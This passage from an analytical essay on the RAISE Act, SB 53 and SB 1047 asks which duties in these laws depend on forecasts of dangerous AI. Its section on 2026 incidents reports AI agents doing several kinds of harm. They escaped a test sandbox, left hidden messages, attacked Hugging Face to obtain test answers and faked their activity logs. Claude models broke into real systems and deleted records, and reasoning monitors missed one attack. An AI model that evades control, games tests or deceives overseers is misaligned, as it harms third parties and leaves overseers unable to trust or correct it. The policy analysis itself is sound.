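In October, Bores told Transformer that the bill was motivated by AI companies' failure to live up to the spirit of the safety promises they made to the White House in 2023. He said they were not doing the right safety checks and were releasing models without public safety documents, which he described as a potential market failure that called for "a basic floor of safety". By his account, the bill was a response to the companies' conduct rather than to a forecast. He may have simplified his motives in hindsight, and his remark about models that did not yet exist suggests that he also had future dangers in mind.

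That autumn, Bores developed the argument in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* with an example of two companies. Company A tests a model for six months, while Company B tests for three, releases first and takes some of A's customers. A then tests its next model for only three months, and later both companies cut their testing to two months and then to one. Neither wants to release a dangerous model, but whichever is more careful loses business. Bores argued that a legal minimum solves this problem because it applies to both companies, and he thought New York's cybersecurity rules had already shown this.

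Bores did mention the speed of AI progress. He opened with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, who had said, in his paraphrase, that they were in a race for transformative AI (usually meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy and society) and that "every second counts". He attributed the hurry to the companies and gave no date of his own. His argument depends on their believing they are in a race, because that belief leads them to cut testing even if it is mistaken. But if dangerous models were twenty years away, shorter tests would do little harm in the meantime.

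Bores's other evidence was about present models. He cited research in *Science* on AI helping non-experts understand how to make risky pathogens, and the MIT class exercise with chatbots and pandemic pathogens. He also described Hexstrike-AI, a tool for defensive security testing. Within hours of its release, people on the dark web were discussing how to use it against companies' systems. "These are not hypothetical scenarios," he wrote. The events he listed did happen, but none was an engineered pandemic or a billion-dollar attack on infrastructure, so the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe still depends on a forecast. The bill would also have applied to a tool like Hexstrike-AI only through the large model it ran on.

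### The opponents

Most of the opposition concerned how the bill would work. Two days before the vote, the AI Alliance (2025), which speaks for developers of open-source AI, called the bill a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people decide how to use it, so the AI Alliance thought it was not feasible to require the original developer to anticipate and prevent misuse.

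The bill partly addressed this by specifying that a developer would be responsible for harm inflicted by someone else only if its own activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and a different design or better safeguards could reasonably have prevented the harm. The AI Alliance called such concepts untested. This criticism had merit, because a court might decide that the reasonable safeguard for an open model was not to publish it.

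The AI Alliance also called training compute a "bad proxy" for risk. Like the critics of SB 1047's threshold, it thought the figure would become outdated as training grew more efficient, and it called the bill obsolete before any vote had taken place. The sponsors had tried to account for efficiency with a clause on knowledge distillation, which means using a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A distilled copy of a frontier model would itself count as a frontier model if it cost more than $5 million to train. But the duties applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a startup below that total would have had no obligations even if it distilled a dangerous model for $6 million. The clause therefore burdened small companies less than the AI Alliance feared, but it also did less to keep up with efficient training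 than the sponsors presumably hoped.

Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill never defined "unreasonable risk" and left its meaning to the attorney general. The bill gave no probability or example, but the attorney general would have had to sue, so a court would have made the final decision. The Reason Foundation also wrongly put the threshold for critical harm at 100 million people seriously hurt, when the figure was 100, and described yearly independent reviews that the sponsors had removed. But some people who favored regulation shared its concern about vagueness. It quoted Jack Clark of Anthropic, who called some key definitions "overly broad/unclear".

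Trade groups made similar complaints. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* warned of "unworkable burdens". The Consumer Technology Association, which had also asked for a veto of SB 1047, sent legislators its *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) three days before the vote. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. The advertisements warned that overregulation would cost New York its startups and technology jobs.

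Only the Chamber of Progress plainly disputed the timing. It told Governor Kathy Hochul that the bill lacked "any demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today". Like Lofgren in 2024, it put the burden of proof on the bill's supporters. They could have cited OpenAI's decision in July to treat a released product as High risk. The sponsors' August claim about a closing window would have been a weaker answer, because it assumes the urgency they were being asked to demonstrate.

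Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, supported holding the developers of large models accountable. But she told the reporter who saw Bores's early draft that a bill limited to catastrophes would miss the workplace surveillance and strain on power grids that AI was already causing. Her objection was about which harms deserve attention, so a precise date for catastrophe would not have answered it.

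### The votes and the governor's rewrite

Bores wrote that nearly every Democrat and a majority of Republicans had voted for the bill in June. MLex's *New York lawmakers announce passage of frontier AI safety bill* (2025) reports that he described the bill as what Americans "have been screaming for" when he announced the result, and Transformer cites polling in which 84 percent of New Yorkers backed it. The legislators' broad support probably didn't depend on a shared forecast of AI capability, because a legislator could vote for a popular bill against large technology companies without any opinion about the next generation of models.

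The legislature sent the bill to Hochul on December 9. City & State New York reports that talks over her proposal to replace the bill's text with California's stalled for a while because she treated it as her best offer and legislators could not accept weakening the bill that much. According to MultiState, she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if they did not accept the replacement. Her stated objection, that the bill was not specific enough, resembles the Reason Foundation's and Clark's complaints.

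Hochul signed the bill on December 19, after the rewrite had been agreed. President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws a week earlier, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The order directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the RAISE Act a prime target.

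The sponsors' announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), repeated the passages about near-future systems and the closing window. Bores added that New York was "seeing around the corner" and seizing a "narrow window" to gain the benefits of AI while managing its risks. He did not explain what would close the window. He could have meant the arrival of dangerous models, the growing dependence on AI that worried California's experts, or Trump's order. Only the first is a forecast about capability, and the remark's timing fits Trump's order at least as well as it fits that explanation.

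The legislature then had to pass the agreed changes as a separate bill, which was introduced in the Senate on January 8, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki. The Senate passed it 58 to 1 on January 28, the Assembly passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27. Hochul had already signed the stricter law on condition that it be replaced, so the near-unanimous Senate vote shows support for the milder one.

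### What the amendment replaced

The sponsors presented the final law as stronger than California's, citing its faster incident reporting, higher fines for repeat violations and new enforcement office. The New York Law Journal (2025) judged that it did "not advance substantively further" than SB 53. Both descriptions are fair, since New York largely adopted California's duties but improved their reporting and enforcement. The final law dropped much of the bill the legislature had passed in June.

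| | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer may not deploy it | No ban; a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment |
| The safety plan | Must describe "reasonable" protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Must describe how the developer handles ten listed subjects |
| Safety tests | The developer keeps records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | The developer publishes summaries of its assessments and their results |
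| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable if it demonstrates an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if death or bodily injury results |
| The developer's own use of a model | The ban applies, except to developing and testing models | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in computing costs | No special rule |
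| An incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury | 72 hours to report | 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority |

The ban on deployment was the provision most closely tied to a forecast, because it would not have blocked any release until a company built a model dangerous enough to fall under it. It was also stricter than Bores described. He wrote that companies could not release models that "their own tests" found unreasonably dangerous, but the New York State Senate text does not limit the ban to those models, so a company whose tests had missed the danger could still have broken the law.

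The amendment also made the law a weaker check on the race between two companies that Bores had described. Under the June text, a company that cut its testing to a few weeks risked a lawsuit over whether its protections were still reasonable. Under the amended law, it can write a short testing period into its framework, publish the framework and follow it. The law prohibits the company from lying about what it does, and customers and journalists may notice the shorter tests, but it sets no minimum length or quality of testing. Losing that minimum matters however quickly AI advances, because the race Bores described was already shortening tests.

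The change to incident reports has more to do with timing. Suppose a thief copies the weights of a model that is almost able to help a novice make a pathogen. The June text would have required the developer to report the theft within 72 hours of learning of it, if the theft demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, as in California, the theft itself becomes reportable only once someone has been hurt, so the faster deadline that New York's legislators won back would not apply before then.

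The amended law also delayed the start of the duties to January 1, 2027. Under the June text, they would have begun in March 2026, ninety days after Hochul's signature. The delay is poor evidence of what lawmakers expected from the next models, even though nine months is a long time if the warning about "near-future" systems is taken literally. The state needed time to set up the office that would receive the reports.

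The amendment also added legislative findings to the RAISE Act, which the June text had lacked. In the New York State Senate text, the legislature declares "concern" that advanced AI systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks" unless developers take care. It explains that incident reports will help the government monitor AI "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. The legislature does not predict when, or whether, such capabilities will arrive. OpenAI had gone further the previous July, when it decided that a model already on sale might have such a capability.

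Another finding relies on Bores's October complaint. The major developers had already promised to publish safety frameworks, but not all of them provided consistent and sufficient information, so disclosure had to be compulsory. Gounardes sponsored both the original bill and the amendment, and his office had repeated its warning about "near-future" systems only three weeks before he introduced the amendment. The conditional wording therefore probably reflects California's model and the agreement with Hochul more than any change in what he expected.

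## How the forecasts fared in 2026, as the laws took effect

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. By the end of July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers. Supporters of the three bills had warned of hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, but they mostly said these dangers "may" come soon, so one year can't refute their forecasts. A stricter test is the threshold for catastrophic risk in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, which is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. By the end of 2026, models had carried out cyberattacks with no meaningful human oversight, which both laws list as a possible cause of catastrophe, but the attacks that developers disclosed did far less damage than the threshold requires.

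### Cyberattacks

OpenAI announced on July 21 that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that the escape happened during an internal test in June and July. The models were running as agents, which pursue a goal over many steps without supervision, and they used a software flaw to reach the internet. About 1,200 agents found a message board where others had left secret messages. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had set them.

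Anthropic then searched its own records. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real systems during exercises built by an outside partner. The models were told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

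Each of these runs lasted at least ten hours with no person directing the steps, which fits the laws' description of an unsupervised cyberattack. The harm Anthropic describes is far below $1 billion. Anthropic had also made an attack likely by telling the models to break into something and switching off the safeguards its products carry. The incidents are therefore good evidence that models can carry out an intrusion unaided, but weaker evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use.

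People were also trying to use AI for their own attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists cyber operations among seven kinds of malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mostly excludes such hacking, because its clause on hacking covers only what a model does without meaningful human oversight. Criminals who direct an AI tool themselves fall outside that clause, however much they steal. SB 1047 had listed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure separately from acts by unsupervised models.

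In September 2024, trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce told Newsom that the threats "in no way appear to be imminent". That claim proved wrong about hacking within two years. Wiener told Mission Local that "we were right, and the critics were wrong", but that also goes too far, because the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed fell far short of the critical harm that SB 1047 aimed to prevent.

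### Biological weapons

In 2024 Wiener wrote that models were "rapidly approaching a dangerous level of capability in building biological weapons". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested a closely related claim in a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

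OpenAI had no evidence from such a trial in April 2025, when it used written tests to judge its models "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. The trial suggests that a model's high score on such tests doesn't easily translate into success for novices in the lab. But a trial of this size can miss a modest effect, and by December 2026 the models it tested were more than a year old.

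The trial's result doesn't contradict the extra precautions that Anthropic took with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI took with ChatGPT Agent in 2025. A company can add safeguards when it can't rule out a danger, without showing that anyone has benefited from its model.

The activity that Anthropic disrupted up to August 2026 included biological misuse as well as hacking. These attempts are not evidence that the people involved would have succeeded. Anthropic's forecast range for serious misuse was perhaps one to three years from August 2024. That period has not ended, so the forecast is still open for biology.

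### Loss of control

SB 53 also treats a model's evasion of its developer's control as a possible cause of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents evaded control in a plain sense when they left the test environment and, according to Mission Local's account of a METR investigation, faked parts of their own activity logs. In early 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* had recorded broad agreement that AI at the time was not capable of loss of control. Its experts meant something more serious than an escape from a test, but by 2026 AI had come closer to being capable of it.

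Anthropic found no coordination between models in its own incidents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what had happened. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that Claude Mythos 5 was reckless and that the model's reasoning was biased toward treating the internet as a simulation. Researchers had rerun the model from chosen points in the record after changing the evidence in front of it. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent.

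Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed a problem this severe. SB 1047 and both enacted laws rely heavily on developers' own tests, so the finding supports the forecast but also weakens the case for relying on those tests.

Monitoring could catch some of what testing misses. When Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. But the monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack. They accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated, so a model can escape notice without trying to hide anything.

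### What happened to the 10^26 threshold

The threshold of 10^26 operations, which was meant to identify dangerous models, has done worse than the forecasts. Wiener had set it just above the largest models of early 2024 because nobody knew what larger models would be able to do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

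Leaving out part of the training doesn't explain the result. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then improve it with further stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks well. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that SB 53 counts all of these stages toward the total. The amended RAISE Act copies California's definitions almost word for word, so it should count them too. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the company's figure also includes reinforcement learning.

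Three invented models show how the count works.

| Training | Operations that count | Frontier model under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10^25 in pretraining, then 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 6 × 10^25 in all, with better methods that make it the more capable model | 6 × 10^25 | No |
| 2 × 10^25, spent learning from the output of a model that used 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25, unless a court adds the larger model's training | Probably not |

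Anthropic has not said which of its models are above the threshold. A commenter replying to backslashN guessed that the Mythos and Fable models are above it and that several Opus models, probably 4.5 to 4.8, are below. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer, because one model over the threshold is enough. But it must publish transparency reports only for new frontier models, and report incidents only if they involve frontier models. Neither duty would cover those Opus models, though two of Anthropic's four break-ins involved Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

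Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway, so the public loses little information for now. A company whose models all stay below the threshold would have no duties under SB 53. The same commenter supposed that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. On those figures, a developer could now match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 operations, and any further efficiency gain would put an equally capable model below the threshold.

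The trade associations had predicted in 2024 that a compute threshold would "become obsolete within a year". They were nearly right, but the threshold is failing because capability grew faster than compute, which undercuts their claim that the danger was not imminent. Earlier drafts had partial remedies. SB 1047's clause on models that matched 2024 performance would have covered an efficient model in 2026 if Wiener had not agreed to delete the date, and the clause on distilled models in RAISE as passed might have covered the third model in the table. Under SB 53, a state department can recommend a new definition of who is covered, but only the Legislature can adopt it.

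Outsiders can't easily check which models are covered. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment relied on outside analysts' estimates that only a few models exceeded the threshold. Kaplan now says public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high. The true number may therefore have been smaller.

A threshold could instead measure something closer to ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set limits for themselves based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. More efficient training methods can keep a capable model under a compute limit, but they also lower its loss, so a limit on loss would still cover it. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit based on loss alone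 would miss dangerous abilities that a model gained in that stage.

### SB 53 in operation

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Of the law's reporting rules, only the one on models that deceive their developers applies before anyone has been harmed. Faking logs in a cybersecurity test could arguably qualify, since the test was not designed to provoke deception. But the deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and the state evidently didn't think it did.

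The public learned of the attack from OpenAI and from researchers at METR and Redwood Research to whom OpenAI had given access. The researchers examined the period from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They agreed not to investigate how effective the company's safeguards had been. In SB 53's first serious test, companies supplied the evidence voluntarily and on their own terms, although the law's supporters had argued that it would produce evidence about AI whenever the danger arrived.

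Even with a wider definition, a 15-day reporting deadline doesn't help much when a developer takes months to notice an incident. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, and the company found it only in August, after a search of about 141,000 records had missed it.

Outsiders can't read any incident reports that companies may have filed. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that these reports are exempt from public-records law and that the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymized yearly summary. Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office enforces SB 53, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI attack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

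Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That depends partly on how much compute OpenAI's models had used, because SB 1047 had the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Nathan Calvin, whose organization had sponsored SB 1047 and who is now at Encode AI, made the more modest claim that the state could by now have begun setting up compulsory audits. Under the bill's final text, audits would have started in 2026.

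Newsom responded on September 18 with an executive order "reviving parts of a bill he vetoed two years ago", as LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) put it. Two months later the state published its recommendations. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists mandatory state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI systems in designing their own successors.

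None of this binds a developer yet, and Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, shows how long that could take. California has signed a law that creates state-approved auditors, with criteria due in May 2027, and another that requires auditors to register from 2029, but neither requires a developer to hire one. New laws ordinarily take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote for an earlier date. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, more than 17 months after OpenAI's disclosure. The lead-time argument, that a legislature can't react quickly once the danger is plain, has so far held up better than any of the dated forecasts.

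### New York and Illinois

New York's law was not in force during any of these events. The state opened its registration portal for developers on November 10, 2026, and the duties begin on January 1, 2027. The bill as first passed would have taken effect before the attack on Hugging Face. The later start may have made little difference, because the amended law borrows California's definition of a critical safety incident. New York would probably not require a report of the same attack in 2027 either, so its faster deadlines would not apply.

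Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. AEI groups it with California's and New York's laws as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an "emerging consensus" on published safety frameworks that includes SB 315 and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. According to *Trust but Verify*, a study by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) of how California should carry out SB 53, the California law inspired those in New York and Illinois.

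The role of forecasts is harder to judge when a state adopts a law already working elsewhere. The state doesn't need its own view of when AI will become dangerous, because it can point to companies already following similar rules. Illinois may still have had such a view, since by 2026, according to Ziosi and colleagues, once-hypothetical risks had become "serious, documented concerns".

### Correct forecasts and past votes

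The Hugging Face attack made the sponsors look prescient, but it happened after the votes on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so it doesn't show why legislators supported the bills. A legislator could have voted yes in 2025 because of the forecast, or ignored the forecast and voted for transparency. Only evidence from the time, such as what legislators said and which provisions they insisted on keeping, can show which reason they had.

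The provisions suggest that few legislators expected anything like the events of 2026. A legislature that foresaw models escaping from tests and breaking into companies would have wanted such events reported, but the final texts of both laws required a report only if the event hurt someone or met the narrow rule on deception. However, Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing it was "no secret" that no company met SB 53's reporting thresholds when the law passed. Legislators knowingly wrote a duty for incidents that had not yet happened, which is equally consistent with an expectation of danger at some point and with the lead-time argument.

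Newsom's change of course is more revealing, because incidents seem to have persuaded him when forecasts had not. In 2024 he had Wiener's and Anthropic's forecasts, and he vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement and outside audits. In 2026, after what his office called "dozens of recent incidents", he asked for plans covering both. Other things had changed too. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but now wanted it tougher, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

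In 2024, eight California members of Congress called the concerns behind SB 1047 hypothetical. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local after the attack that they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna still thinks regulation belongs at the federal level, an objection that does not depend on how soon the danger comes.

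## Which duties depend on an early forecast

Suppose lawmakers in California and New York had all agreed in 2025 that no model would be able to cause a catastrophe before 2045. Some duties in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act would still have been worth having, because they do some good before a dangerous model exists or impose very little burden until one does. Other duties in those laws, and the main requirements of SB 1047, would have lost most of their purpose.

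The table lists the duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended RAISE Act. The last three rows come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| Duty | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Being a large frontier developer | How the developer handles ten subjects, such as danger thresholds, safeguards and the security of unreleased weights | The public | Fine |
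| Transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Basic facts about the model; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments | The public | Fine |
| Incident report | A critical safety incident | Date, short description, why it qualifies, whether it involved internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; New York's new office within 72 hours | Fine |
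| Urgent notice | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The incident | A suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours | Fine |
| Summary of risk from internal use | An assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's own use of its models | A summary, normally every three months | The same state offices, in confidence | Fine |
| Ban on false statements | Any statement about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | No material falsehoods | Anyone | Fine |
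| Whistleblower protection (California only) | An employee's report of catastrophic danger or a violation | No retaliation; large developers also run an anonymous channel | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers | Lawsuit by the employee |
| Shutdown capability (SB 1047) | Start of training | Ability to halt training and every copy the developer controls | None | Share of training cost |
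| Outside audit (SB 1047) | Every year from 2026 | Report on the developer's compliance | The public, with redactions; Attorney General in full | Share of training cost |
| Release ban (SB 1047) | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | No release, and no internal use beyond training and testing | None | Share of training cost |

California's fine is at most $1 million per violation. New York's is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states, the section on fines covers only large frontier developers, so it sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident or lies about catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have capped fines at 10 percent of a model's cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million. Those fines would mostly have applied only after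 harm.

### Publishing and telling the truth

The ban on false statements does not depend on a forecast, because a company that lies about its safety tests misleads people whether or not the model is dangerous. The ban also covers exaggeration. A developer that claimed its model had a frightening ability it lacked, in order to make the product sound powerful, would be making a false statement about catastrophic risk. Both statutes exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest and reasonable forecast that turns out wrong does not violate the ban.

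The case for transparency reports doesn't depend on an early forecast either. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued in September 2025 that the "model cards" companies already published varied widely in detail, which could make some models look safer than others when they weren't. In a letter of support that the committee reproduced, Anthropic warned that without SB 53 developers might "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs in order to compete. Anthropic was writing about "increasingly powerful models", but competition would create the same temptation even if those models stayed harmless until 2045.

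A smaller frontier developer's transparency report needs only a web address, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. The report costs almost nothing to produce but contains very little information about danger. The large developers' summaries of their risk assessments are more informative, even when the developer reports finding nothing dangerous.

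The case for requiring frontier AI frameworks depends partly on an early forecast. One of the ten subjects, the security of unreleased weights, matters now because thieves have commercial reasons to steal even a harmless model. Most of the others concern catastrophic risk. A developer that expected no such risk for twenty years could describe its approach in a few pages, since neither law sets a minimum amount of testing. It would still have to follow its framework, review it every year, and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. Over twenty years, this would create a public record of what each company considered dangerous and how often its views changed.

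A published framework also makes it easier to hold a company to its promises. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 does not prescribe particular safeguards. But whichever law the state relies on, it can more easily bring a complaint about missing safeguards against a company that has published what it promised to do.

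### Reports to the state

If twenty years passed with few serious AI incidents, incident reporting would place little burden on developers, but the state would also learn little from it, because most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm. A single injury from a loss of control would count, so the state might still receive a few reports early.

SB 1047 had a wider trigger. A developer would have had to report within 72 hours any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm, for example because weights escaped, important controls failed or a model acted on its own. Such reports could have reached the state before anyone was hurt. However, a developer convinced that its models were harmless could have argued that a failed control had not increased that risk.

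The twelve-day difference between California's and New York's reporting deadlines could matter if a stolen or runaway model were still doing harm, but it hardly matters for a report meant to help lawmakers learn. The trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. Both laws partly address this by letting the company amend its report later. New York's deadline can also start running earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened.

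The 24-hour rule is meant for emergencies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the example of a developer that detects that its model helped develop a bioweapon. But the rule applies only once there is a critical safety incident, and help with a weapon probably doesn't become one until the weapon has hurt someone. A legislature that expected such weapons soon would have had a strong reason to make the rule cover the committee's example.

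Of the disclosure duties in the two laws, the duty to summarize risk from internal use depends most on an early forecast. The committee wanted these summaries because "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment", and transparency reports cover only released models. That is a good reason if companies are already running dangerous models in private. If they aren't, a large developer reporting every three months for twenty years would send the state 80 summaries with no such models to report. Customers and outside researchers would learn nothing from them, because they are confidential. The trade associations called the quarterly schedule unnecessary, but a developer can set a different one in California if it is reasonable, and in New York if the new office agrees.

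### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees who report that the developer has violated the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Protecting reports of violations makes sense under any forecast, but California's general labor law already provided most of that protection. It covers employees who report that their employer has broken a statute, and SB 53 confirms that they can still use it. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, breaking a company safety policy can now also violate the law.

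SB 53's main addition is protection for reporting a catastrophic danger when nobody has broken a law. An employee could rarely use this protection if the danger were twenty years away. The enacted text covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. They removed contractors, so the outside testers whom companies hire to attack their models have no protection under this chapter. SB 1047 would have protected contractors and some unpaid advisors.

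SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines catastrophic risk more broadly than the rest of the law does. Its definition covers any foundation model, meaning a broadly trained, general-purpose model of any size. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from a model below the compute threshold, although the developer would not have to publish a transparency report about that model.

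### The heavier duties in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a shutdown capability before training each covered model. If dangerous models do not arrive until 2045, a shutdown system built for a 2026 model will not help, because that model will be long out of service. Little effort might be wasted, since a company that runs a model only on its own servers can probably switch it off already. But the bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down their customers' training, which would have been harder to justify for models that nobody thought dangerous.

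The emergency shutdown power in California's November 2026 recommendations goes further than SB 1047, which left it to developers to describe when they would shut a model down. A state official who disagreed would have had to go to court. The Governor of California ties the new proposal to recent incidents, so evidence about existing models now supports a duty that SB 1047's supporters mostly had to justify with forecasts.

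Audits have two purposes, and only one depends on an early forecast. Checking that a company did what it said is useful at any time. SB 1047's auditors would also have checked whether the developer had met its duties to guard against critical harm. If no such harm were possible before 2045, every developer would have paid for that part of the audit each year until then without making anyone safer. But training auditors takes time, so a state that wanted good audits in 2045 would still have to start some years earlier.

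The release ban would also have burdened developers in a world without dangerous models. Before each release, a developer would have had to assess the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. A court might also have found an unreasonable risk where the developer had found none. If dangerous models were twenty years away, the ban could only have produced false alarms until then, and each one would have kept a useful model from the public. Those false alarms may be worth accepting to stop a dangerous model if such models are close. Moses points out that no California law yet sets a standard that a model must meet before release.

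### Breach notification as a precedent

States have required companies to report security failures for more than twenty years, and they did not need to predict a catastrophe to do so. In 2002 an intruder got into a California state data center that held payroll records for about 265,000 public employees, who learned of it only weeks later. The legislature then passed the first state breach-notification law, in force since July 2003. It requires businesses to tell California residents when an unauthorized person has acquired their unencrypted personal data. People who receive the notice can change a password or cancel a card.

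New York's Department of Financial Services went further in 2017 with the kind of rule that Bores later cited in support of the RAISE Act. The rule required banks, insurers and other financial companies to assess their risks, write a cybersecurity program, certify their compliance every year and report serious cybersecurity events within 72 hours. The amended RAISE Act uses the same deadline and puts its new office in the same department. The SHIELD Act of 2019 required any business holding New Yorkers' private data to take reasonable security measures, and extended the state's breach-notification rules to cases where an intruder merely had access to the data.

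These precedents show that states can require written safety plans and prompt reports without predicting when a disaster will happen. They are fairly close precedents for frontier AI frameworks, though financial regulators in 2017 could draw on established practices such as encryption, while AI developers had far fewer.

Data-breach notification laws are a poor precedent for incident reporting, because breaches were already common when legislatures passed those laws. Lawmakers could count breaches and see within a year or two whether notices were reaching people. When SB 53 passed, by contrast, no company had had an incident that met its thresholds. A duty to report events that have not yet happened requires some expectation that they will, even if no one can say when.

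The triggers differ too. California's breach law requires a company to report stolen data, such as card numbers, even if no one has misused it, but SB 53 requires a developer to report stolen model weights only if the theft has led to harm. Following the breach law more closely would have made every theft of a frontier model's weights reportable, as drafts of SB 53 did until September 2025.

### What it costs to wait

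A hypothetical example shows how much the risk of waiting depends on the forecast. Assume that dangerous capability, if it hasn't already arrived, has the same chance of arriving each year, and that it has a 50% chance of arriving within T years. The chance that it hasn't arrived is 1/2 after T years, 1/4 after 2T years, and 2^(-L/T) after L years. So the chance that it arrives during a delay of L years is 1 - 2^(-L/T).

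| Median arrival (T) | Chance in any one year | Chance during a two-year delay | Chance during a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
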